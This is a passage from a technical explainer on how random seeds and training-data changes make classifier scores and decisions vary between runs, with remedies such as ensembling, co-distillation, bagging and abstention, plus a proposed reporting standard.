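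This reasoning applies better to punishment than to medicine. An unnecessary operation and a missed disease both harm patients, so always taking the lowest score does not clearly favour them.

### When people only consult the score

If a person makes the final decision, a different score may not change it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested this during the 2022 admissions cycle of a highly selective US university.

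Lee and colleagues trained two models to predict an applicant's chance of admission. They used the same features and method for both, but trained one on a single year's applications and the other on two years'. The models were similarly accurate, yet they placed 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in different deciles (tenths of the ranking). For each application, the researchers chose at random which model's decile to show the admissions officers, who did not know which model had produced it.

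Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by an estimated 0.42 percentage points. The standard error was 0.33 points, so the result is compatible with no effect at all. Nor did a larger gap between the two scores produce a consistently larger effect:

| Gap in deciles | Effect of showing the higher score when it came from model 1 | Effect when it came from model 2 |
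|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.7 points | −0.3 points |
| 2 | −1.1 | +1.4 |
| 3 | −3.7 | +1.0 |
| 4 | +2.8 | +3.7 |
| 5 | +3.8 | −4.7 |
| 6 | −2.4 | 0.0 |

The experiment rules out average effects much larger than one percentage point, but even a one-point effect would matter because few applicants get into this university. In the disputed cases, about 4.0% of applicants got in when officers saw the lower score and 4.4% when they saw the higher one. An increase of one point would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter, and the data do not rule that out.

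The reason the effect was so small is also unclear. Lee and colleagues point out that officers may have given the scores little weight, or may have relied on them but ignored modest differences. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the scores mattered, but strong applicants would tend to get both high scores and offers even if officers never looked at the scores.

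The set-up limits what we can conclude from the result about retraining. The two models had different training data, not just different seeds, and both consisted of decision trees. Officers saw a decile rather than a probability, alongside essays and recommendation letters. The university used the scores to direct attention and never applied a threshold to them.

Elsewhere, officials have responded to scores in different ways. Lee and colleagues describe Stevenson and Doleac's study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores but used the scores less over time. Lee and colleagues also cite a randomised trial by Imai and others in which showing judges a pretrial risk score had little overall effect on their decisions.

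An advisory score can also influence a case after the people it was meant to advise have rejected it. Singh and Castillo cite press reports from Catalonia of several cases in which evaluation teams lowered an inmate's risk level and explained why, but prosecutors still used RisCanvi's original high score to oppose release.

### When the score triggers the action

When a system acts on the score automatically, no one can discount the variation. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) gives the example of health systems that use risk-score cutoffs to select patients for extra care, sometimes automatically and sometimes by referring them to a clinician. Where selection is automatic, flips at rates like the 6% to 11% that Miller and Blume found near the threshold would directly change which patients get extra care.

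A system like this can be sensitive to other arbitrary choices. Zhang and Chu kept each model and threshold fixed and changed only how computers carried out the calculations. Slightly less precise multiplication on one graphics processor reversed 41 of 204,204 decisions by a small language model. But when they ran a larger model in a much coarser number format, it classified 54% of people as employed instead of 45%. Such a change affects far more people than the few whose scores are right at the threshold.

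The admissions result shows that experienced staff with plenty of other information can make decisions that depend little on the choice of model. It is weak evidence about automatic systems, such as a hospital that enrols every patient whose score is above a cutoff, because no one there weighs the score against other information.

### What a changed decision costs

Even if the seed changes a decision, there is a good argument that the change often does little harm. Suppose a preventive treatment always works and costs 1 per patient, and each untreated patient who falls ill costs 5. If a patient's true probability of illness is p, the expected cost is 1 with treatment and 5p without it, so the hospital should treat the patient when p is at least 0.2.

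(The earlier formula for network attacks would give 1/6 because it charges only for false alarms. Here the hospital also pays to treat patients who really would have fallen ill.)

The extra cost of making the wrong decision is then

|5p − 1| = 5 × |p − 0.2|

| True probability | Cost of treating | Expected cost of not treating | Extra cost of the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
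| 0.20 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

If a run gives a score of 0.19 to a patient whose true probability is 0.25, it leads to the wrong decision and adds 0.25 to the loss from the decision. The same wrong decision adds 2, eight times as much, when a run gives a score of 0.15 to a patient whose true probability is 0.60.

Flip rates are therefore a poor guide to harm. If the first patient is wrongly refused treatment in 40% of runs, the average added harm is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. If the second is wrongly refused it in only 5% of runs, the average is the same, 0.05 × 2 = 0.10. Yet two runs disagree about the first patient 48% of the time and about the second less than 10% of the time.

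Across a whole population, small errors in the scores cost very little. Suppose that patients' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that each score differs from the true probability by a normally distributed error with a small standard deviation s. Adding up the results over all patients gives approximately

share of wrong decisions = 0.8 × s

average extra cost per patient = 2.5 × s²

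If s is 0.03, about 2.4% of patients get the wrong decision, but the extra cost averages only 0.002 per patient. Perfect decisions would still cost 0.90 per patient, so the errors add about a quarter of one percent. Doubling s doubles the number of wrong decisions and quadruples the extra cost. This suggests that a developer should worry more about runs that are badly wrong than about frequent flips at the threshold.

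This calculation assumes that scores near the threshold belong to patients whose true probabilities are also near it. Calibration guarantees that only on average. Two runs might give a patient scores of 0.15 and 0.25 when the true probability is 0.60. Although the scores differ by only 0.10, withholding treatment because of the lower one is a mistake with a loss of 2.

It also matters whose gains and losses determined the threshold. Suppose a bank earns 1 if a loan is repaid and loses 9 if it isn't. The bank should lend when the probability of repayment is at least 0.9. If an applicant's probability is exactly 0.9, the bank expects to do equally well whether or not it lends. But the applicant might lose a business without the loan, and that loss is just as large when the probability is near the bank's threshold.

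### Equal treatment as a separate demand

People can also object to unequal treatment even when the variation does little harm on average. In the earlier hospital example, groups B and C have the same true recovery rate, but at a threshold of 0.80, one model accepts B and refuses C, while the other, equally accurate model does the reverse. A patient in the refused group can object that people with the same prospects were accepted, and that the other model would have reversed the result.

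Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that developers should consider arbitrariness as a third measure alongside accuracy and group fairness. They show that methods designed to improve group fairness while keeping accuracy high can increase disagreement between models about individuals. A model can therefore do well on accuracy and group fairness while its treatment of particular people depends heavily on an arbitrary choice.

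But people disagree about whether anyone has a right to a decision free of arbitrary choices. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports the philosophical view that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself, though it can be wrong when some other right is at stake. On this view, refusing someone a loan because of their race is wrong because it is discrimination, whether or not it is arbitrary. The view has some force, since people often regard lotteries as fair, and a lender that chooses its customers inefficiently mainly harms itself.

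Medicine may be one of the exceptions. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* suggests that patients cannot meaningfully consent to a decision if its rationale varies unpredictably between equally valid models. It leaves open to what extent patients have a right to consistent treatment. The concern about consent seems strongest where the model largely determines the treatment, since patients routinely consent to one doctor's judgement when another might have advised something else.

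Ganesh and colleagues add that arbitrariness matters more when people have no equivalent opportunity elsewhere. A rejected job applicant can usually apply to another employer, but a defendant gets one verdict, and a patient may get only one chance at an early diagnosis.

They also identify the opposite danger, that many institutions will make the same decisions about the same people. Suppose 30% of runs would reject a loan applicant. If five lenders use independent runs, the chance that all five reject the applicant is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If all five use the same run, the chance is 30%. Variation between runs can therefore protect people from being rejected everywhere, even though it makes each lender's decision more arbitrary. It offers no such protection when a single hospital or court makes the decision.

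### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes developers responsible for the accuracy of their high-risk AI systems, which include certain medical devices and tools used in education and employment. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the Act requires developers to report performance for specific individuals, and that disagreement between similarly accurate models is a suitable measure of it.

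Their argument starts from Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy. The European Commission, in a request to the bodies that write technical standards, defined accuracy broadly as a system's ability to perform its task, not just the share of correct predictions. Frohnapfel and colleagues also cite Article 13, which covers instructions for the organisations that use a system, and Annex IV, which covers technical documentation for the authorities. Both mention performance or accuracy for "specific persons".

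They conclude that high overall accuracy is not enough. If half of the comparably accurate models would accept a job applicant and half would reject them, those models cannot reliably judge that applicant. Frohnapfel and colleagues measure this disagreement by the conflict ratio, the share of models that give the less common label, which ranges from 0 to 0.5. In the invented cat photograph example, two of five runs pass the 0.80 threshold, so the ratio is 0.4.

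The Act supports this argument less than their quotations suggest, because they leave out part of the phrase. On the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which shows the text as of July 2026, the Act asks for performance regarding "specific persons or groups of persons", and only "when appropriate". The Commission's *Annex IV* page has the same phrase about persons or groups. A developer could reasonably conclude that accuracy figures for groups, such as women or people over 60, are enough without figures for individuals.

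Another part of Annex IV supports this reading. It asks developers to describe their assumptions about the "persons or groups of persons" for whom they designed the system. At the design stage, a developer usually knows what kinds of people the system will affect, but not who they are. Neither provision mentions retraining or alternative models.

Frohnapfel and colleagues call their method one possible way to comply with the Act. They doubt that developers would learn much about the people a system later assesses by testing individuals during development, so they suggest that developers supply a tool for checking each new person. They acknowledge that their advice to organisations using such systems goes beyond what the Act currently requires.

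The general duty in Article 13 may be a better basis for their proposal. It requires enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. A doctor who doesn't know that retraining could move a patient's predicted risk by ten percentage points may well misinterpret the score. This argument also relies on an interpretation of a broad provision rather than on an explicit rule.

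A low conflict ratio also would not show that a prediction is accurate. In one of Frohnapfel and colleagues' simulations, either label was equally likely to be correct for half of the test cases. Decision trees trained on the same data with different seeds and settings still largely agreed about many of these cases. Varying the training data as well revealed much more of the conflict. A developer who compared only seeds could therefore report low conflict ratios for people whose outcomes are unpredictable.

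These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as education and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. By October 2026, only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had been published, and it covers quality management. The others are still in development and could specify whether developers must report accuracy for individuals or only for groups.

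## Ways to reduce, detect or report the variation

The simplest response is to fix the seed. This makes training repeatable on suitable hardware, but it only hides the variation between seeds, so the result is just as arbitrary. If a photo service fixes the seed that gave the cat photograph a score of 0.55, every retraining on the same data will give 0.55 again, but a seed that gives 0.97 would be equally repeatable.

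A fixed seed also helps only if nothing else changes. Summers and Dinneen's networks disagreed on 10.6% of labels after a one-bit change to a single weight, so adding one patient to the training data could plausibly have a similar effect.

### Averaging several runs

A more effective remedy is to train several networks and average their softmax scores. Suppose the score of one input has a standard deviation of σ across runs, and a developer averages K independent runs. The variances of independent quantities add up, and dividing a sum by K divides its variance by K². Therefore

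variance of the average = (K × σ²) / K² = σ² / K

standard deviation of the average = σ / √K

Averaging the scores of n separately trained classifiers should divide the standard deviation by about √n. The expected score does not change, so the coefficient of variation should fall by about the same factor. Zech and colleagues tested this by dividing their 50 X-ray classifiers into five groups of ten and averaging the scores within each group. The mean coefficient of variation fell from 0.543 to 0.169, close to the expected 0.543/√10 = 0.172. Infiltration, the finding with the largest standard deviation, had its standard deviation fall from 0.042 to 0.013, as expected.

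The returns from averaging more runs diminish quickly, because each halving of the standard deviation takes four times as many runs. Averaging two runs leaves 71% of the original standard deviation, five leaves 45%, ten leaves 32% and a hundred leaves 10%.

How much this helps a decision depends on where the average score lies. Take a threshold of 0.80 and two patients whose scores both have a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs. If the scores are normally distributed, these are the chances that two retrainings lead to different decisions:

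| Patient's mean score | Single runs | Averages of 10 runs | Averages of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.850 | 27% | 0.2% | almost 0 |
| 0.805 | 50% | 47% | 27% |

Even with an average of ten runs, the decision for the patient at 0.805 is nearly as likely to go one way as the other. Averaging makes such cases less common but does not eliminate them.

Averaging also improves the scores. Because −ln p is convex, the loss of an average score is never higher than the average of the separate losses. For the five cat scores, the average loss is 0.269 and the loss of their mean, 0.78, is 0.248.

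Averaging ten networks takes ten times as much computing as using one, both for training and for every prediction. Distillation, which trains one more network to imitate the average, avoids the extra computing at prediction time. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tried this with two teacher networks, which took three times the normal computing for training. On ImageNet, churn fell from 15.2% to 12.9%, but surrogate churn, which uses scores, fell only from 35.0% to 34.0%. The imitating network has its own random seed, so it brings back some of the variation that averaging had removed.

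Averaging cannot correct an error that every run shares. In the earlier hospital example, averaging the two models gives the same scores as Roth and colleagues' procedure. Groups B and C get their true rate of 0.75, but A and D keep the wrong scores that both models gave them, so the average is less well calibrated than either model.

But the average separates group A from both B and C, which neither model did. With enough new labelled patients, the hospital could replace each averaged score with the recovery rate observed at that score, and all four groups would get their true rates. Recalibrating either model alone could not achieve this, so it makes sense to average first and calibrate afterwards.

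### Training networks to agree

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduces churn in some settings. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' experiments, it lowered churn from 8.4% to 5.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.2% to 26.8% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy also rose, so part of the reduction in churn comes from fewer mistakes.

A network's lead on an input is the difference between its highest and second-highest scores. Two networks can give the input different labels only if the sum of the absolute differences between their scores, taken over all classes, exceeds the smaller of their leads. A developer can therefore try to reduce churn further by bringing the networks' scores closer together or by making their leads larger.

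Co-distillation brings the scores closer. It trains two networks at the same time, with different initial weights, and penalises them for disagreeing:

loss = cross-entropy of network 1 + cross-entropy of network 2 + β × average disagreement

The developer chooses β. The disagreement on one training example is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' scores, KL(p, r) + KL(r, p). With two classes, this equals the gap between the scores multiplied by the gap between the logit differences. It would be 0.42 × 3.28 = 1.38 for the first and fifth cat runs, and 0.06 × 1.16 = 0.07 for the fourth and fifth. After training, the developer keeps one network and discards the other, so prediction takes no more computation than usual.

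The entropy regulariser makes the leads larger. It needs only one network and adds a penalty for uncertain predictions:

loss = (1 − α) × cross-entropy + α × average entropy of the scores

Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained each version ten times. For co-distillation, which trains two networks to agree with each other, they compared single networks from separate training runs, not the two networks from the same run.

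| Data | Method | Training cost | Churn | Surrogate churn | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary training | 1× | 26.8% | 37.2% | 15.2% |
| | Entropy regulariser | 1× | 26.6% | 34.6% | 17.4% |
| | Co-distillation | 2× | 17.7% | 25.0% | 11.4% |
| | Both | 2× | 17.1% | 24.1% | 11.6% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary training | 1× | 15.2% | 35.0% | 3.7% |
| | Entropy regulariser | 1× | 14.9% | 32.9% | 6.2% |
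| | Co-distillation | 2× | 11.5% | 28.7% | 2.4% |
| | Both | 2× | 11.1% | 22.9% | 3.9% |

Co-distillation cut churn by about a third on CIFAR-100 and a quarter on ImageNet, and it also improved accuracy and calibration. It reduced churn more than distilling from two teachers did, and needed less compute for training.

The entropy regulariser barely changed churn and made calibration much worse on ImageNet. Calibration gets worse because the regularised loss is not a proper scoring rule, so even a network that minimised it perfectly would be overconfident. For example, if the true probability that a digit is a 4 is 0.70, the expected loss is lowest at a score of 0.75 when the regulariser's weight α is 0.2, and at 0.90 when α is 0.5.

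Some of the fall in surrogate churn may also be misleading, because the metric divides every score by the largest one. Raising confidence therefore shrinks the values for the other classes, even if confidence still varies as much between runs. A developer who needs only stable labels might accept this, but co-distillation without the regulariser looks like the better choice for anyone who uses the scores to judge uncertainty.

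Even with co-distillation, the results depend on the form of the penalty. An earlier version used cross-entropy between the two networks' scores instead of the symmetric divergence. On ImageNet it had the lowest surrogate churn of any method, 18.4%, but a calibration error of 12.0%. Bahri and Jiang (2021), in *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn*, instead used soft labels, made by blending each training label with those of similar examples. This often reduced churn more than the alternatives they tested, including co-distillation.

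### When the training data change too

In May 2026, Prastalo and Jablonka reported results that at first seem to contradict the case for averaging. They used nine chemistry datasets with between 304 and 4,658 training examples, for tasks such as predicting whether a molecule crosses the blood–brain barrier. For each dataset they trained a small network ten times, each time on a different bootstrap sample. A bootstrap sample is the same size as the original training set but is drawn from it at random with replacement, so some of the original examples appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all.

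Two such networks differed in accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the dataset, but gave different labels to 8.0% to 21.8% of test molecules. When one class was much rarer than the other, the networks disagreed more often on its molecules. In one of the blood–brain barrier datasets, they disagreed on 18.0% of the molecules that do not cross the barrier and 5.2% of the much larger group that do.

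Prastalo and Jablonka then compared several remedies. A deep ensemble averaged five networks with different seeds, all trained on one bootstrap sample. Bagging averaged five networks, each trained on its own bootstrap sample. Their own method, twin-bootstrap, trains two networks together. The table gives the churn between two independently trained versions of each remedy.

| Dataset | Single network | Deep ensemble of 5 | Bagging with 5 | Twin-bootstrap |
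|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver injury (DILI) | 16.8% | 17.0% | 8.4% | 14.1% |
| Enzyme substrates (CYP2D6) | 13.3% | 13.4% | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Transport protein (Pgp) | 10.3% | 10.5% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| Enzyme inhibition (BACE) | 16.1% | 15.8% | 9.7% | 5.7% |
| Light-emitting molecules (TADF) | 12.7% | 12.2% | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| Heat stability (MOF-thermal) | 21.8% | 17.2% | 11.3% | 7.7% |
| Blood–brain barrier (BBB-Martins) | 8.0% | 7.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
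| Blood–brain barrier (BBBP) | 8.5% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| Mutations (AMES) | 15.2% | 14.6% | 8.0% | 6.9% |

Bagging cut churn by 40% to 54% on one random split into training and test data, and by 35% to 62% on two other splits. Deep ensembles helped noticeably on only one dataset. Two other methods that use a single training sample, averaging predictions over random dropout patterns and averaging a network's weights over the course of training, also gave no consistent improvement.

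The results for scores differ slightly from those for labels. Deep ensembles reduced the symmetric divergence between scores on every dataset, by 5% to 45%. Bagging reduced it by 83% to 89%.

There is no contradiction with Zech and colleagues' result, because the two studies vary different things. If V(seed) and V(data) are the variance of a score between seeds and between training sets, the average score has a variance of

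five seeds on one training sample: V(seed)/5 + V(data)

five seeds on five training samples: V(seed)/5 + V(data)/5

In the earlier example of a patient with two possible training sets, V(seed) was 0.0025 and V(data) was 0.01, for a total standard deviation of 0.112. Averaging five seeds reduces this only to 0.102, because most of the variation comes from the data. Averaging over five training samples as well reduces it to 0.050. All 50 X-ray classifiers had the same training data, so V(data) was zero in that comparison and averaging could reduce all of the variation.

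Bagging probably helps less with new data than these figures suggest. Both bagged models in the experiment drew their samples from the same pool of molecules, so with enough samples their averages would converge and the churn between them would disappear. Collecting new molecules would change the pool, and bagging cannot average over that change. The test also puts deep ensembles at a disadvantage, because developers would normally train them on the whole pool, which would have removed the variation between bootstrap samples.

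### The twin-bootstrap method

Twin-bootstrap combines bagging with co-distillation:

1. Draw two bootstrap samples from the training data. On average, about 40% of the original examples end up in both.
2. At each step, take one batch from each sample and run both networks on both batches.
3. Calculate each network's cross-entropy on the batch from its own sample.
4. Calculate the symmetric divergence between the two networks' scores on both batches, multiply it by a number λ, and add it to the two cross-entropies.
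5. Update both networks to reduce the total, and repeat.
6. After training, average the two networks' scores for every prediction.

With λ at zero, twin-bootstrap is bagging with two networks. Prastalo and Jablonka chose λ on one dataset, BACE, by taking the largest value they tried that kept accuracy within two percentage points of ordinary training. They used that value, 300, on the other eight datasets. Twin-bootstrap had lower churn than two-network bagging on seven of these eight, with about the same training time. Over all nine datasets, the median reduction in churn relative to two-network bagging was 45%.

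Such a strong penalty can reduce accuracy. On MOF-thermal, accuracy fell by 7.1 points. On an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a λ of 300 reduced it from 88% to 62%. Retuning λ for that network gave a value of 10, which cut churn from 11.1% to 5.0% with almost no loss of accuracy. Users of the method need to choose λ for each type of network, and the result on MOF-thermal suggests checking it on each dataset too.

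Twin-bootstrap also reduced the divergence between scores by 98% to 99%. This reduction alone doesn't show that the scores are useful, because a network that gave every molecule the same score would reduce the divergence by 100%. Prastalo and Jablonka warn that a model can be stable and wrong. They report accuracy but not calibration, so it remains unclear whether the steadier scores are also good probabilities.

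They attribute the improvement mainly to varying the data, but one of their tests suggests that the penalty matters a great deal by itself. When both networks trained on the same bootstrap sample, churn still fell on 10 of 11 datasets. The average fall over all 11 was 5.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 points when the networks trained on separate samples. A deep ensemble also trains its networks on one sample, but without a penalty for disagreement, and it reduced churn far less.

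### Finding the unstable inputs

Where developers cannot remove the variation, they can try to find the inputs it affects. The cheapest way is to train one more network and see where it disagrees with the first. Prastalo and Jablonka ranked test molecules by such disagreements and asked how many of the label changes among all ten networks a reviewer would catch by checking the top 30%. With one extra network the answer was 48% to 83%, depending on the dataset, while checking a random 30% would catch about 30%. (They also give a range of 58% to 100%, but that requires all ten networks.)

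They report that ranking by disagreement works better than ranking by the entropy of a single network, which needs no extra computation. The top tenth of the disagreement ranking contained 25% to 60% of label changes, compared with 21% to 47% for the entropy ranking, and the disagreement figure was higher on every dataset.

They describe this as a comparison with one extra network, but they appear to have ranked the molecules using all ten. With ten networks, a molecule can change label in at most 25 of the 45 pairs, or 55.6%. On MOF-thermal, where average churn was 21.8%, the top-ranked tenth of molecules could therefore contain at most 0.1 × 0.556 / 0.218 = 25.5% of all label changes, and the reported figure is 24.6%. A single extra network only separates molecules that changed label from those that did not, and a ranking that crude is unlikely to come so close to the maximum. If they used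 all ten networks, they tested the ranking on the same label changes that produced it. One extra network is clearly better than chance, but its advantage over entropy is less certain than the published comparison implies.

Disagreement between existing models can also help predict which cases will switch label after a future update. Watson-Daniels and colleagues trained sets of similarly accurate networks on income, credit and mortgage data and recorded which test cases got conflicting labels. They then changed the training data and retrained. When the update changed 5% of the data, 73% to 91% of the cases that switched label had already received conflicting labels. When it doubled the data, the share was 44% to 68%.

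For the standard networks, the unstable group made up only 2% to 5% of all test cases, so it was an efficient warning. Watson-Daniels and colleagues also tried a type of network designed to detect inputs far from its training data. It was less stable, with conflicting labels for 10% to 14% of cases. Evidently, a network designed to estimate its own uncertainty can still give different answers when retrained.

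### Abstaining when the runs disagree

A system can also abstain when its networks disagree. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proposed a way to do this with a statistical guarantee. Several networks trained with different seeds each vote for a label. The system then tests whether the two most popular labels could plausibly be equally common among all possible runs. If so, it abstains. Otherwise, it returns the label with the most votes.

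The test is the same one used to check whether a coin is fair. With ten networks, a vote at least as uneven as 9 to 1 would occur by chance 2.1% of the time, so a 9 to 1 vote passes at the usual 5% level. A vote at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur by chance 10.9% of the time, so the system abstains when the vote is 8 to 2. With five networks, the system always abstains at this level, because even a unanimous vote would occur by chance 6.25% of the time.

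For any input, the probability that the system returns a label other than the most common one across all possible runs is at most the chosen level. On seven standard datasets, Black and colleagues found that ensembles of ten models never gave conflicting labels when they answered, and in most cases abstained on 1% to 5% of inputs. The most common label may still be wrong, and one ensemble may answer where another abstains.

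Counting votes for a label also misses variation in the scores. Ten networks that all label a photograph "cat" would pass the test even if their scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.97. A developer could fix this by counting how many networks score the input above the threshold in use. In the earlier example of an input that passes a threshold of 0.90 in 65% of runs, ten networks would be too evenly divided to pass the test about 91% of the time, and the system would correctly treat the decision as unstable.

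A proposal from September 2026 keeps the scores. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, calculate for each input

consistency = |average score − 0.5| − average change in a network's score when the input changes slightly

and send inputs with low consistency to a person. For text, they make the slight changes to the numbers that represent it inside the network. The five cat scores average 0.78, which is 0.28 from the boundary. If small changes to the photograph moved each network's score by an average of 0.06, its consistency would be 0.22.

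In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned 100 BERT-type networks to recognise paraphrases, all with error rates within three percentage points of the best. They set the review threshold so that at most about 32% of cases went to a person, 15 points above the full ensemble's error rate of about 17%. About 40% of errors escaped review with a single network, about 25% with an ensemble of three, and about 15% with all 100. An ensemble of ten was enough for most of the improvement.

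These results support using several networks for review decisions, but the consistency measure doesn't directly capture how far the networks' scores differ from each other. It uses their average score and each network's sensitivity to small changes. The ambiguous digit and the shoe from the earlier example both average 0.70, so they would get the same consistency unless the networks happened to be more sensitive around one of them. The mathematical guarantee does not solve this problem, because it covers only inputs on which every network's score is already close to the average. Banerjee and colleagues also did not set out to find the best rule for sending cases to a person, so a simpler rule might work as well.

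### A minimal report

None of these methods removes the need to measure the variation that remains. Zech and colleagues asked in 2019 for studies to state how consistently the final model, whether one network or an ensemble, scores individual patients. Prastalo and Jablonka propose listing churn beside accuracy, and they point to a 2023 precedent in medicine, where Riley and Collins retrained clinical models on 1,000 bootstrap samples and called for routine stability checks. Churn alone would miss changes in score that leave the label the same, so a report on a classifier whose scores matter needs at least the following:

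| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Number of runs and what varied between them | 50 runs on the same data; the seed changed the initial weights, data order and dropout |
| Spread of scores for each input | ePIW: median 0.06; above 0.21 for 5% of patients |
| Flip rate at the threshold in use | eDFR at 0.80: average 0.04; above 0.20 for 7% of patients |

The number of runs determines how far to trust the reported standard deviation and rate of decision flips. If scores are normally distributed, the standard deviation estimated for one input has a typical error of about 35% with five runs, 24% with ten and 10% with 50. Detecting rare flips takes even more runs. If 5% of runs would reverse the decision for a patient, there is a 60% chance that none of ten runs will show the reversal, and an 8% chance that none of 50 will.

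Averages over all patients can hide which patients' scores vary most. When Miller and Blume trained a two-layer network on new samples of 500 cases, the average ePIW was 0.21 for patients with a true risk below 0.1 and 0.49 for those with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5. Real patients' true risks are unknown, but a developer can group patients by their average score across runs and report the spread and flip rate for each group.

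Developers should also measure the variation of the system they will deploy. A hospital that plans to average ten networks should compare several such averages, as Zech and colleagues did with five groups of ten. If it expects to retrain on new records, it should repeat the measurements with resampled training data and report those results separately, because a flip rate measured by changing only the seed could be much too low.
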